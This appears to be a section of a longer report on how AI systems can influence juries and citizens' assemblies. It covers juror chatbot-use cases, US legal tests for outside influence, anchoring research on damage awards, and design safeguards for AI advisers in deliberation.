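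In England and Wales, it is a crime for jurors to research their case during the trial, punishable by up to two years in prison under section 20A of the Juries Act 1974, which Parliament added in 2015. Research includes asking questions, about the law as well as the facts, so the ban would almost certainly cover consulting a chatbot, although the Act doesn't mention chatbots. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, a conviction also disqualifies a person from jury service for ten years.

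### Jurors who used AI

In the best-known American case so far, a juror apparently used Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to write a complaint about another juror. The plaintiffs in the Florida trial accused Walmart, Walgreens and CVS of flooding counties with opioid prescriptions. ABA Journal's *Judge declares mistrial in opioid case with deadlocked, squabbling jury* describes the juror's note, which accused the other juror of bullying and of grabbing the writer without consent. The judge dismissed a juror on a Friday and declared a mistrial the following Monday, after a 51-day trial. The jury had reported a deadlock on its 14th day of deliberations.

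The mistrial resulted from the deadlock, not from the use of AI, but the judge had to assess a serious accusation partly from a note that a model had apparently helped to write. Röttger and colleagues found that writers seemed more confident and less angry to readers when AI had helped with their paragraphs, so such a note could give a judge the wrong impression of a juror. To get a useful draft, the juror may also have had to describe confidential deliberations to a commercial system.

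Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that during jury selection in Georgia on June 16, 2026, the court clerk told the judge that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and passed the information on to others who were waiting. The judge held that person in contempt, sent everyone else home and rescheduled the trial for November. Because nobody had presented evidence yet, the court lost only two days of jury selection.

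Courts have much more experience with jurors who do ordinary internet searches. On the same day as the Georgia incident, a Los Angeles judge declared a mistrial in a civil case against the singer Chris Brown. Curcio (2026), in *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*, reports that a juror had done research online and shared it with other jurors. The Justice Gap, a British magazine about law, describes a murder trial in Wales in which a juror read a Guardian article about joint enterprise, the law on when several people share guilt for a crime. An usher overheard the juror explaining it to the others, and the court had to select a new jury.

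Jurors who do their own research can harm other people. In one English case, a juror looked up the defendant and told other jurors what he had found, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Former Cheshire Police officer jailed for researching a defendant*. The court discharged the jury, and vulnerable witnesses had to testify again at a second trial in August 2022. The juror pleaded guilty in May 2023 and received six months in prison.

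In Georgia, Los Angeles, Wales and England, the jurors told other people what they had found. A juror who asks a chatbot at home and tells no one would probably never appear in a list like this one. According to the National Law Review article, there were no known reports as of June 2026 of a court overturning a civil verdict because a juror used AI, but some use had presumably gone undetected. The small number of known cases is therefore poor evidence of how many jurors consult AI.

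### When a court orders a new trial

If a US court learns only after the verdict that jurors received outside information, it has to decide whether the verdict can stand. The main precedent is Remmer v. United States, in which someone had tried to bribe a juror and the FBI had investigated the incident during the trial. The Supreme Court held in 1954 that private communication with a juror about the case is "presumptively prejudicial", meaning that a court assumes it harmed the defendant unless the government proves otherwise. In 1956, the Court ordered a new trial because nobody could say that the juror had remained free to decide independently.

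Lower courts disagree about what the government has to prove. Hudson and colleagues represent Erik Maund, whom a federal jury in Tennessee convicted in November 2023 of conspiring to commit murder for hire. After the trial, court staff discovered they had given the jury nine exhibits the judge had not admitted and left out three the judge had admitted.

The nine exhibits included a recording and its transcript, in which one of Maund's co-defendants said that another, Adam Carey, hadn't known about the matter. This hurt Maund, whose defence was that Carey had committed the murders without Maund's knowledge. The judge had ruled that if Carey used the recording, Maund could respond with testimony that Carey had said nobody cared about the victims. Carey then chose not to use it, but the jury received it anyway, without Maund's response.

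The trial judge ordered a new trial in September 2024. In February 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, reversed that order because it concluded that the jury would have convicted Maund anyway. Maund's lawyers argue that the court applied the wrong test. They divide the lower courts into three groups.

To see how the tests might apply to AI, suppose the juror in the burglary trial also asked the chatbot what "beyond reasonable doubt" means. Suppose it answered that 90% certainty is enough, a figure the judge never gave, and the juror repeated the figure to the other jurors.

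| What the court asks | Courts that take this approach | Likely result in the burglary case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the information influence the jury's deliberations? | First, Second and Ninth Circuits; several state courts | A new trial, unless the government can show that the answer didn't affect the jurors |
| Would the verdict have been different without it? | Third, Sixth and Tenth Circuits | The conviction stands if the other evidence is overwhelming |
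| Several factors, with no clear rule about the strength of the evidence | Some other courts | Hard to predict |

This account comes from Maund's lawyers, who had reason to make the division among lower courts look serious, since the Supreme Court is more likely to hear a case when those courts disagree. The lawyers rely mainly on Supreme Court decisions, including Mattox and Remmer, in which they say the Court looked at the effect on the jury and not at the strength of the other evidence. Courts on both sides of the division can cite a later decision, United States v. Olano (1993), in which the Court asked whether an intrusion had affected "the jury's deliberations and thereby its verdict". Maund's lawyers read "thereby" to mean that information which harms the defendant in the deliberations also affects the verdict. Courts that uphold convictions on the strength of the other evidence require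 a separate effect on the verdict.

The second test can spare witnesses a pointless second trial, which is a benefit given what happened in the English case. But judges who use it have to guess what the jury would have decided without the information. A judge could perhaps do this for one false fact by discounting it and looking at the remaining evidence. It would be particularly difficult in the burglary example, because the jurors may have weighed all the evidence against the wrong standard of proof.

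In the Solicitor General's *Waiver* (2026), dated June 5, the government gave up its right to respond to Maund's petition unless the Court asked it to. The petition is not on the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for June 29 or its list for June 30, so the disagreement among the lower courts remained unresolved at the end of June.

### Reconstructing a private chat

Before a court can apply any of these tests to a juror's use of AI, it has to find out what happened. The National Law Review article points out that the court would need to know which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked, what the chatbot answered and how the answer affected the deliberations.

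Even establishing that a juror used a chatbot may be difficult. Casey (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*, reports on a Massachusetts murder trial that ended in a mistrial on September 4, 2026. The defence asked the judge to obtain records of a juror's calls and texts during deliberations. Nobody has alleged that the juror used AI or accused the juror of wrongdoing. But a list of calls and texts would not normally show whether a juror had used a chatbot.

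Investigators can learn more from the phone itself. New York Appellate Digest's *Juror Misconduct, Including Communications with Third Parties and Web Browsing* describes a murder case in which a juror exchanged text messages about the trial. A forensic examination of the phone found evidence of deleted messages and browsing history. ABA Journal's *Doc convicted of murder gets new trial because of juror's texts* reports that New York's highest court sent the case back for a new trial, partly because of the juror's dishonesty.

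If the chat is gone, the court can't reliably recreate it. Anyone can look up the Guardian article that the Welsh juror read, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The answer can also depend on earlier messages, what the system has stored about the user and updates by the developer. The burglary juror's chatbot might give 90% one day and 95% the next, or no number at all. Lawyers could ask it the question a hundred times and count the answers, but that would only show what the juror probably read.

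A saved chat may be better evidence of a juror's outside conversation than courts usually get. If a juror asks a neighbour about the case, the court has to rely on two people's memories of the conversation, but a chatbot account may keep every word and the time of each message.

It is harder to establish how an AI's answer affected the jury than what the answer said. Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) allows jurors to testify that outside information reached them, but not about how it affected their thinking. A court therefore can't ask the burglary jurors whether the 90% figure changed their minds. The Second Circuit instead considers how the information would probably affect a typical juror. Experiments on chatbots' default answers help only a little, since an average effect across thousands of people doesn't show how one answer affected one juror.

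A missing chat record can hurt either side. The Remmer presumption of prejudice applies only if the defence can show, without the record, that a juror asked a chatbot about the case. The government may then have to prove that the chatbot's answer was harmless, even though nobody can produce it.

### When an AI system suggests a sum

Civil juries often have to put a price on pain or disability, which have no obvious market value. Lawyers usually suggest a figure, and it has a large effect on the award. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (1996), the psychologists Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein had students act as jurors in the case of a woman who blamed a contraceptive pill for her ovarian cancer. The students all received the same facts, but the amount she requested varied.

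| Amount requested | Average award (rounded) |
|---|---|
| $100 | $990 |
| $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 |
| $1 billion | $490,000 |

Raising the request from $20,000 to $5 million made the average award about twelve times as large. Going from $5 million to $1 billion raised it only about another 11%, which suggests that people stop adjusting much once a number becomes absurd. The requests also affected how likely the students thought it was that the pill had caused the cancer. An inflated request can therefore influence judgments of fault as well as the size of the award.

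Later research found similar effects with more realistic materials. In *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (2016), Campbell, Chao and colleagues showed 776 mock jurors a shortened medical malpractice trial on video. The plaintiff's lawyer asked some of them to award $250,000 for pain and suffering and others to award $5 million. The higher request made the average award several times as large, although it slightly reduced the plaintiff's chance of winning.

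Real jurors can be more critical. Diamond, Rose and colleagues studied recordings of jury deliberations in Arizona civil cases for *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (2011), and found that jurors were often openly sceptical of the amounts plaintiffs' lawyers had requested. The study shows that jurors can recognize a lawyer's figure as one side's opening bid, but it was not an experiment, so it can't show what the same juries would have awarded after a different request.

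They might not treat an AI system's figure that way. Suppose the plaintiff asks for $2 million and the defence suggests $200,000. A juror privately asks a chatbot, which replies that such injuries typically bring $600,000. In the jury room, the juror says only that $600,000 sounds fair. The others don't know where the number came from, and neither lawyer can explain why this injury is worse or milder than the typical one.

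The chatbot's number could have this effect without any special authority. In the Olympic forecasting experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues, figures with an AI label had about as much influence as those with an expert label. The chatbot's figure is different because the opposing lawyers can't challenge it.

There would be a reasonable case for giving jurors a figure if everyone knew about it. Jurors often get little guidance on pain and suffering, so similar injuries can lead to very different awards. A range based on past verdicts might be a better starting point than a lawyer's demand. But someone would have to decide which past cases count as similar. The range could also be skewed, because cases that settled have no verdict to include and very large awards are more likely to make the news. If courts everywhere used the same tool, it could repeat one mistake in thousands of trials, as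 a shared adviser could across assemblies.

### What a court could approve

A tool for jurors could help them find exhibits or understand the judge's instructions without suggesting sums. *At the Edge of Reason* (Yong, 2025), a law journal article on juries and AI, notes that people without legal training can struggle with legal terms and complicated cases. In a trial as long as the Florida opioid case, jurors may also remember a document from the third week and have no quick way to find it. An approved tool could make them less likely to consult ChatGPT in secret. Such a tool should be compared with the current situation, in which jurors may misunderstand an instruction without anyone outside the room finding out.

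Courts already allow some outside help in the jury room. The National Association of Attorneys General describes United States v. Briscoe, in which a technician showed jurors how to play video evidence. The judge had announced this in open court, and neither side objected. The technician spent five to twenty minutes in the room, and no juror remembered speaking to him. In April 2025 the Tenth Circuit declined to presume that he had prejudiced the jury.

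The Tenth Circuit contrasted this with two older cases. In Little v. United States (1934), a court stenographer read the judge's instructions aloud in the jury room and could have misread them or stressed the wrong words. In United States v. Freeman (1980), an FBI agent who had testified against the defendant operated the tape player without the defence lawyers' knowledge.

None of these cases involved AI, but they suggest how a court might assess it. A search tool that returns exhibits word for word resembles the technician in Briscoe, as long as both sides know about it. A chatbot that explains "reasonable doubt" in its own words is closer to the stenographer in Little, but riskier because it writes new sentences instead of reading existing ones. Freeman would be relevant if a party to the case had built the tool, such as when jurors use Gemini in a lawsuit against Google.

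Search tools also select what jurors see. If a juror searches for "safety complaints" and the tool lists ten of 4,000 documents, the jury may conclude that there were no other complaints. A tool that counted the complaints in each store and drew a chart would go further, because it would produce an analysis that no witness had presented and no lawyer had questioned. The National Association of Attorneys General asks a similar question about video: are jurors who slow down or enlarge a recording examining the evidence or creating new evidence? Courts would have to answer the same question about searches, and would probably find it easier to approve a tool that only retrieves documents.

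The mistake in the Maund case could happen with such tools too. If staff loaded the wrong files, the system would search them and might lead jurors to an exhibit that the judge had excluded. But both sides could inspect the list of files and correct it before deliberations began, which nobody did with Maund's binders.

For explanations, the safest approach would be to have an AI system draft the judge's replies to jurors' questions. Jurors who don't understand something can already send the judge a note, and the judge normally discusses the reply with the lawyers before answering. The AI system would draft the reply from the instructions, the judge and both sides would check it, and every juror would receive the same text. This would be slower than a private chatbot, but each side could still object. If the draft defined reasonable doubt as 90% certainty, the lawyers could have that definition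 removed before any juror saw it.

Researchers could test this with mock juries that watch the same trial. Some would get only the written instructions, some could also send questions to a judge, and the rest could use an AI tool that answered from the instructions. The researchers would compare how well the jurors understood the law, and how often the juries convicted or how much they awarded. The juries would have to deliberate as groups, because a misunderstanding does less damage if another juror corrects it than if every juror got it from the same tool. Better understanding would count in the tool's favor, but a difference in verdicts would be harder to interpret. Jurors who understand "reasonable doubt" better might convict less often for good reason, so the researchers would need to check whether a judge's explanation changed verdicts in the same way.

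## Which designs and rules limit the influence

A court can limit an AI system's influence on a jury by keeping the system out of the jury room. A city that wants to give its assembly an AI adviser needs other safeguards. The easiest is a warning on the screen, but warnings had no reliable effect in the writing experiments. The alternatives take more work because organizers have to change how members use the AI or have people check its output.

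### An AI that asks questions

An adviser that only asks questions can't anchor members on a figure or leave half the evidence out of an answer. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT tested whether such a chatbot could prepare people for a discussion.

Each of the 1,173 American participants read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7, then spent seven minutes on one of three activities, which the researchers had assigned at random before the briefing. Some people talked to the chatbot about their view. Others wrote down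 what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes in a group of three with no AI present, and rated it a last time. Within each of the 391 groups, all three members had done the same activity.

The chatbot's system prompt covered the same questions as the written exercise. It limited replies to two or three sentences and ruled out praise, criticism and persuasion. The chatbot could ask how a policy would work in practice or raise a point from the other side. If people wanted a fact, it suggested that they look it up.

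One participant who supported the Medicaid rule couldn't explain how it would work. The participant had also mentioned the importance of health, so the chatbot asked how that fitted with having to work for health insurance. The participant noticed that the argument was circular, and later told the group that the rule might unfairly hurt people too ill to work. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

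| | AI questions | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change before the discussion, in either direction | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from first to last rating, in either direction | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Change during the discussion in the gap between a group's most extreme ratings | −0.56 | −0.45 | −0.37 |

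The researchers measured the quality of the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a scoring scheme for political debate whose criteria include justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than the video groups (*d* = 0.31) and the writing groups (*d* = 0.27), where *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with an expected 50% if the chatbot had no effect. The written exercise made no detectable difference.

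The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start (*d* = 0.38) but not in the others (*d* = 0.04). Only 88 groups lacked opposing views, so the estimate for those groups is imprecise. Most assemblies would resemble the groups that disagreed, because organizers choose diverse members.

Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might give higher scores to the kind of argument that the chatbot encourages. Its group scores closely matched those of a second Google model (*r* = 0.88). Human raters also scored 108 messages, and their totals matched Gemma's fairly well (*r* = 0.70), but their scores for respect for the groups a policy affects hardly matched at all (*r* = 0.05). This sample is too small to show whether people would have found the same improvement.

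People who talked to the chatbot changed their minds earlier, but not more overall. This fits Goodin and Niemeyer's idea that people can deliberate in their own heads before they meet. Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot did not steer anyone. Alone, the totals are weak evidence, because people can change their minds by the same amount in different directions. The similar direction of change in average opinion under all three conditions is more reassuring. Still, the experiment covered only three policies, and the researchers warn that even a carefully designed neutral AI could subtly steer opinion.

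Opinions converged most in the groups that had talked to the chatbot. The researchers tested whether each condition's convergence differed from zero but did not report testing whether the conditions differed from each other, so the larger figure for the chatbot groups could be due to chance. That figure covers only the discussion, not any change in the spread of opinion while people were talking to the chatbot. If the difference is real, an AI that offers no opinion of its own can still make a group's views more alike. The experiment doesn't show whether that happened because members understood each other better.

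These results don't apply to ordinary chatbots, which normally answer questions. A chatbot that refuses to answer also leaves members without facts they need, such as what a bus lane costs.

Questions can frame an issue too. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), the full version of DemocracyNext's paper on deliberation tools, describes a similar tool in Japan called Cartographer. After an expert has spoken, members use it on their own to work out what they think and what they don't yet understand, and each table then looks at the results on a screen. Shutaro Aoyama, one of its developers, warns that the order of the questions and the language of the summaries still shape what people think. In the traffic-budget assembly, "How long does it take you to get to work?" and "Where would you not let a child cross the road?" would start members thinking about different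 things, although neither contains any advice.

### Writing down a view before consulting AI

Another safeguard is to have members record and discuss their own views before they consult the AI adviser. After the hearings on the traffic budget, each member would write down what share should go to cycling, their main reason, an option they want the assembly to consider and something they still don't know. Members would then compare notes at their tables. The organizers would keep the notes.

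The rule mainly targets anchoring and homogenization, because members start from their own figures and reasons. It could also limit the AI's control of the agenda, because a member who has written "congestion charge" is more likely to notice if the AI's six options don't include one.

In Yan's experiment, the student teachers who judged first were much less likely to copy misleading advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives a second reason for the rule. In one of its experiments, people without AI advice said "I don't know" about 35% of the time, compared with 1% for people who had it. Raising the financial stakes increased the rate among people with AI advice only to 7%. Assembly members need to notice what they don't know so that they can question experts about it.

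A paper form may be enough to get people to admit gaps in their knowledge. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who wrote down their thoughts admitted a gap, compared with 22% of those who talked to a chatbot. The researchers suggest this is because every form included a question about gaps, whereas the timing of such questions was left to the chatbot.

Writing down a view also has drawbacks. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalized AI advice, notes that people often discount advice far from their initial judgment. A member who has written down an estimate of 25% might therefore dismiss a well-supported suggestion of 10%. However, the paper also notes that some clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it.

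The notes would at least let organizers measure how much the adviser influenced members. The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* used a measure of this kind:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a member starts at 25%, hears 10% from the AI and ends at 16%, they have moved 9 of the 15 points towards the AI's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means that the member ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. The pathologists' average weight was 0.51. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether doing so made their answer better or worse, so bad advice still influenced them even though they had judged first.

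In an assembly, members would also be listening to each other, and the formula would count any change that came from the discussion as the AI's influence. To separate the two effects, organizers could have half the tables consult the adviser while the others kept talking, and compare how much members' views changed in each half.

The rule costs little money but takes time. Organizers would have to schedule the AI session well before the final afternoon, because time pressure made the pathologists rely on the AI more. Members who find writing hard could dictate their notes to a facilitator. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because members go home between meetings and can use chatbots there. Chwalisz and colleagues note that people who have already explored the topic with a chatbot may arrive with answers instead of questions.

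### Several models, or opposing briefs

Using several AI models protects against the slant of any one of them when their errors differ, but it can make things worse when they share an error.

Suppose a kilometre of bus lane costs €4 million, and three models estimate €4.9 million, €5.0 million and €5.1 million. As with the ten assemblies that shared an adviser, averaging would not remove the error they share. Members would see three similar figures and might reasonably conclude that the cost was well established. The same could happen with political slant, since models from different developers often share default positions.

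*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested how people respond to panels of AI systems. Participants made a decision, saw the predictions of three or five systems, and decided again. With three systems, they relied on the AI more when all three agreed. With five, a single dissenting system weakened the pressure to conform. But disagreement among the systems did not necessarily make people's decisions more accurate, because it only showed them that at least one system was wrong.

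A more promising approach is to have one model write opposing briefs, such as the best case for wider roads and the best case for safer junctions. This addresses framing directly, and Druckman's experiments give some reason to expect it to work, because seeing the opposite wording largely removed the effect of the first. Bruinsma and colleagues found in Sweden that models mostly argue for the side they are told to support, so this approach also depends less on a model's default position.

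Someone still has to choose the two sides, and briefs on roads and junctions would leave out buses. One brief may also be better than the other. A city could ask a drivers' association and a pedestrians' group to correct the brief for their own side, much as newDemocracy's plan lets government and opposition challenge the briefing book. Members, who have little time, would then have more to read.

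AI could also suggest points that nobody in the room has made. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) describe a tool that transcribes a conversation live and generates comments from the perspective of absent people who have a stake in the decision. They tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators said the tool started new discussions and raised perspectives they had not considered, but they also found some comments too general and worried about relying on AI to understand other people.

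Chwalisz and colleagues object to using such simulations in place of testimony. They cite the Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, where hearing from people affected by the law was one of the most important moments. A simulated wheelchair user might mention ramps in general but miss the particular kerb that a real one knows is too high. Organizers could avoid much of this problem by using the tool early, to decide whom to invite.

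### Correcting the summary in the room

An AI summary can omit a minority's point or put it under the wrong heading. Showing members the summary before they leave lets them object while they still remember what they said. This helps preserve the range of views in the assembly's record and prevent unintended changes to its agenda.

In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, the 40 members of a citizens' assembly deliberated in seven languages. The assembly used Dembrane, a transcription tool that can also summarize conversations and translate the results, as DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* describes. According to Chwalisz and colleagues, every member received a summary in their own language at the end of the day, after a facilitator had reviewed it. Without the tool, members could hardly have followed what tables speaking other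 languages had discussed.

Consultation Guru reports that Dembrane's makers claim almost 3,000 projects and about 6,000 hours of recorded dialogue in two years. These figures show how widely people use the tool but not how accurate it is. There seems to be no published figure for how often members correct its summaries or how many errors they miss. Evidence from another setting suggests that they would miss many, since people in Röttger and colleagues' study rarely edited the AI's paragraphs about their own opinions, and a summary of a whole table's conversation is harder to check.

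An assembly could measure how often members catch errors in the summaries by planting some. With 20 tables, the organizers might distort one point in each of ten summaries and remove one point from each of the other ten, then tell everybody and restore the correct text. If members caught eight of the distortions but only three of the omissions, their checking would protect well against bad wording but poorly against lost topics.

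Omissions would probably be easier to spot if each table listed the three points it most wants on record before seeing the summary, and if members checked the summary individually, since four people may be happy with a summary that leaves out the fifth. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used 4,500 judgments to evaluate summaries from the perspective of individuals. It found that summaries tend to under-represent minority positions, which is a good reason to ask every member whether their point is included.

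Checking a summary may also be a poor substitute for writing it. A facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that sorting ideas into themes "is the heart of the process". Others had noticed participants' energy drop when AI did the sorting. Zakia Elvang, a practitioner, compared the effect to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own discussion. These are practitioners' impressions rather than measurements. Jorim Theuns, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Dembrane, so he has a commercial interest in the view that AI summaries are acceptable if members revise them.

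### Publishing the settings and testing the answers

Openness and oversight mainly limit the power of whoever configures the AI. An organizer could publish the system prompt, the list of sources and the exact model version, and keep a log of members' conversations with the AI. A panel of people with opposing interests would have to approve the adviser before the first meeting, as it might approve the briefing book. For the traffic budget, the panel might include a drivers' association, the bus company, a disability group and local shopkeepers.

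Li and colleagues published their chatbot's full system prompt, so outsiders can see that it gave the chatbot each person's first rating before the conversation began. A panel might want to remove that information, because a model given a member's position can more easily produce answers the member wants to hear.

A published prompt doesn't reveal how the model will select facts. Aoyama writes of his own tool, "Transparency addresses intentional bias; it doesn't solve emergent framing effects." The panel would therefore have to test the answers. It could ask the same questions in the words of a driver, a cyclist and a bus passenger and count how often each consideration comes up. If congestion appeared in 80 of 100 answers about bike lanes and injuries in only 25, the panel could ask the organizers to change the prompt, or decide that the difference is justified. It could also use DeliberationBench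 to check whether the adviser moves opinion in the opposite direction from past deliberative polls. The panel would have to repeat its tests whenever the developer updated the model.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) includes a form, the "Democratic System Card", that could help with such a review. It is meant for democratic decisions about AI, such as which rules a model should follow, but its questions also fit a traffic budget. The form covers 13 aspects of a process. The "robustness" questions, for example, are about how vulnerable the process is to manipulation, and the "legibility" questions are about whether outsiders can find, understand and verify the reasons and inputs behind a decision. Other questions cover the authority that receives the decision and the public's trust in the process.

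The card ends by rating how much power the process deserves, from 0 to 5. At level 0, the authority decides alone. At level 1, the assembly only informs the authority. At level 2, the authority must carry out the assembly's decision unless it amends or vetoes that decision through a procedure set in advance, and at level 3 the decision is binding. At level 4, certain conditions automatically trigger a binding process, and at level 5 democratic bodies also control when and how to hold such processes. A city might accept a lightly tested AI adviser at level 1, where officials can still catch a mistake, but require much stricter tests at level 3.

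The card assesses the whole process, not just the AI model. This is useful because a neutral chatbot can't make up for a question that leaves out pedestrian safety. But a process could get a good overall card even if its AI adviser is badly slanted, so the panel would still need its own tests of the model. Ovadya and colleagues present the card as a tool for planning and evaluation, and they don't test whether assemblies that use it make better decisions. They also provide templates that an AI model can fill in first. An official who edits such a draft could anchor on it, like anyone else who starts from an AI's text.

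Logs would show what the adviser told members, which courts often can't find out after a juror has used a chatbot. But members would lose some privacy. They may not ask a basic question if others will read it, and removing names may not hide who asked in a group of 100, where only one person might have asked about a wheelchair and a particular bus stop. An organizer could let the panel read a sample of the logs and publish only totals.

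A panel also has weaknesses. Opponents may strike out each other's best facts until the adviser has little information left to give. The commissioner would probably choose the panel's members and so regain some of the agenda-setting power, though in a form that outsiders can see.

### Which tasks to leave to members

Chwalisz and colleagues propose limiting AI's influence based on what members learn by taking part. They describe seven "deliberative muscles", skills that grow with practice and weaken without it. For each, they distinguish tools that build the skill from tools that replace it. The table gives some of their examples.

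| Skill | Tools that could build it | Tools that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Questions about a member's own values | A chatbot that infers a member's position from demographic data |
| Reasoning | Briefings in the form of podcasts or videos | AI that weighs the arguments for members |
| Dialogue | Live translation and captions | AI that drafts a member's contribution |
| Vulnerability (sharing feelings and tolerating conflict) | AI that points out a strong objection the group has passed over | AI that softens harsh language |
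| Collaboration | A first summary that the group revises | A finished summary of "what you said" |
| Imagination | A search for what others have already tried | AI that describes the future for the group to discuss |
| Facilitation | Private prompts for an inexperienced facilitator | AI that decides who speaks and when |

The distinction comes from the complexity scientist David Krakauer. In principle, it is easy to test by taking the tool away and seeing whether people can still do the task. People who have trained with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without one. An assembly could run this test by withdrawing its AI tools for the last weekend and comparing its discussion with that of an assembly that never had them.

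Few such tests exist, so most entries in the table are informed guesses. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had used AI for only ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once it was taken away. This is some reason for caution, but briefly solving problems with AI is unlike spending several weekends in argument with other people. Li and colleagues tested a chatbot based on one of the examples for self-reflection. Their results support using it before a discussion, but they studied a single ten-minute conversation and did not measure a lasting skill.

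The loss would matter more if assemblies teach their members something. DemocracyNext cites studies in which members became more tolerant of other political views, trusted fellow citizens more, and talked about politics more with family and colleagues. A city that cares only about getting a good traffic budget might still accept a tool that replaces these skills. Chwalisz and colleagues recognize this trade-off but don't claim a general answer.

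A tool that builds members' skills can still steer them. The paper classes AI that filters members' questions for experts as a tool that helps with reasoning, because members write the questions themselves. But the filter determines which evidence they hear, and it could easily drop the question about kerbs. A rule on delegation would therefore need a second part that protects the agenda. For the traffic budget, AI could translate, transcribe and find documents without special permission. It could draft summaries and shortlists of questions if members also saw what it had left out. Members would name the options and write the recommendations themselves.

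Human helpers can also replace members' skills. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that when a facilitator does all the facilitating, the group gets no better at running its own discussion. On this view, an AI system that helped members take turns as facilitator could teach them more than an expert who always did the job for them.

### What it would cost to refuse AI

A ban on AI would protect members from the developer's influence but leave the organizers' influence unchanged. Members would still depend on other people for information. At the French climate convention, the governance committee chose the speakers and did not always invite the experts members asked for.

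Restricting AI could also help those who already have an advantage. Chwalisz and colleagues note that briefing packs are often long and dense, so people with more time and education are more likely to read them, and that the most confident speakers can dominate a table. AI could lower some of these barriers. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* discusses using language models to simplify text for people who struggle with the original. In Esch, translation let people take part who could not have followed a discussion in a single language.

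Li and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this argument. Compared with the video, the written exercise mainly raised the scores of the strongest contributors, while the chatbot raised scores across the whole range. This was a secondary analysis based on the AI judge's scores, but it suggests that a safeguard without AI, such as asking everyone to write down their thoughts, may help the weakest contributors least.

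*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes the broader case that AI can prompt people to reflect, support their exchanges and combine their contributions at a small extra cost per person, without reaching conclusions for them. The argument works well for reflection and translation. It is weaker for combining contributions, because a system that condenses thousands of opinions has to decide which differences matter, and the paper acknowledges that minority views are often lost at this step.

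AI might also widen gaps between members that it could help close. In the town-planning experiment, people learned the project's cost only if they thought to ask, and people with more education may be better at knowing what to ask. Others distrust AI and would avoid using it or stay away from the assembly. An organizer could reduce both problems by offering the same help from a person and sharing every useful answer with the whole room. With members' consent, the organizer could also compare how much people of different backgrounds use the adviser and whose points reach the final text, to find out who benefits.
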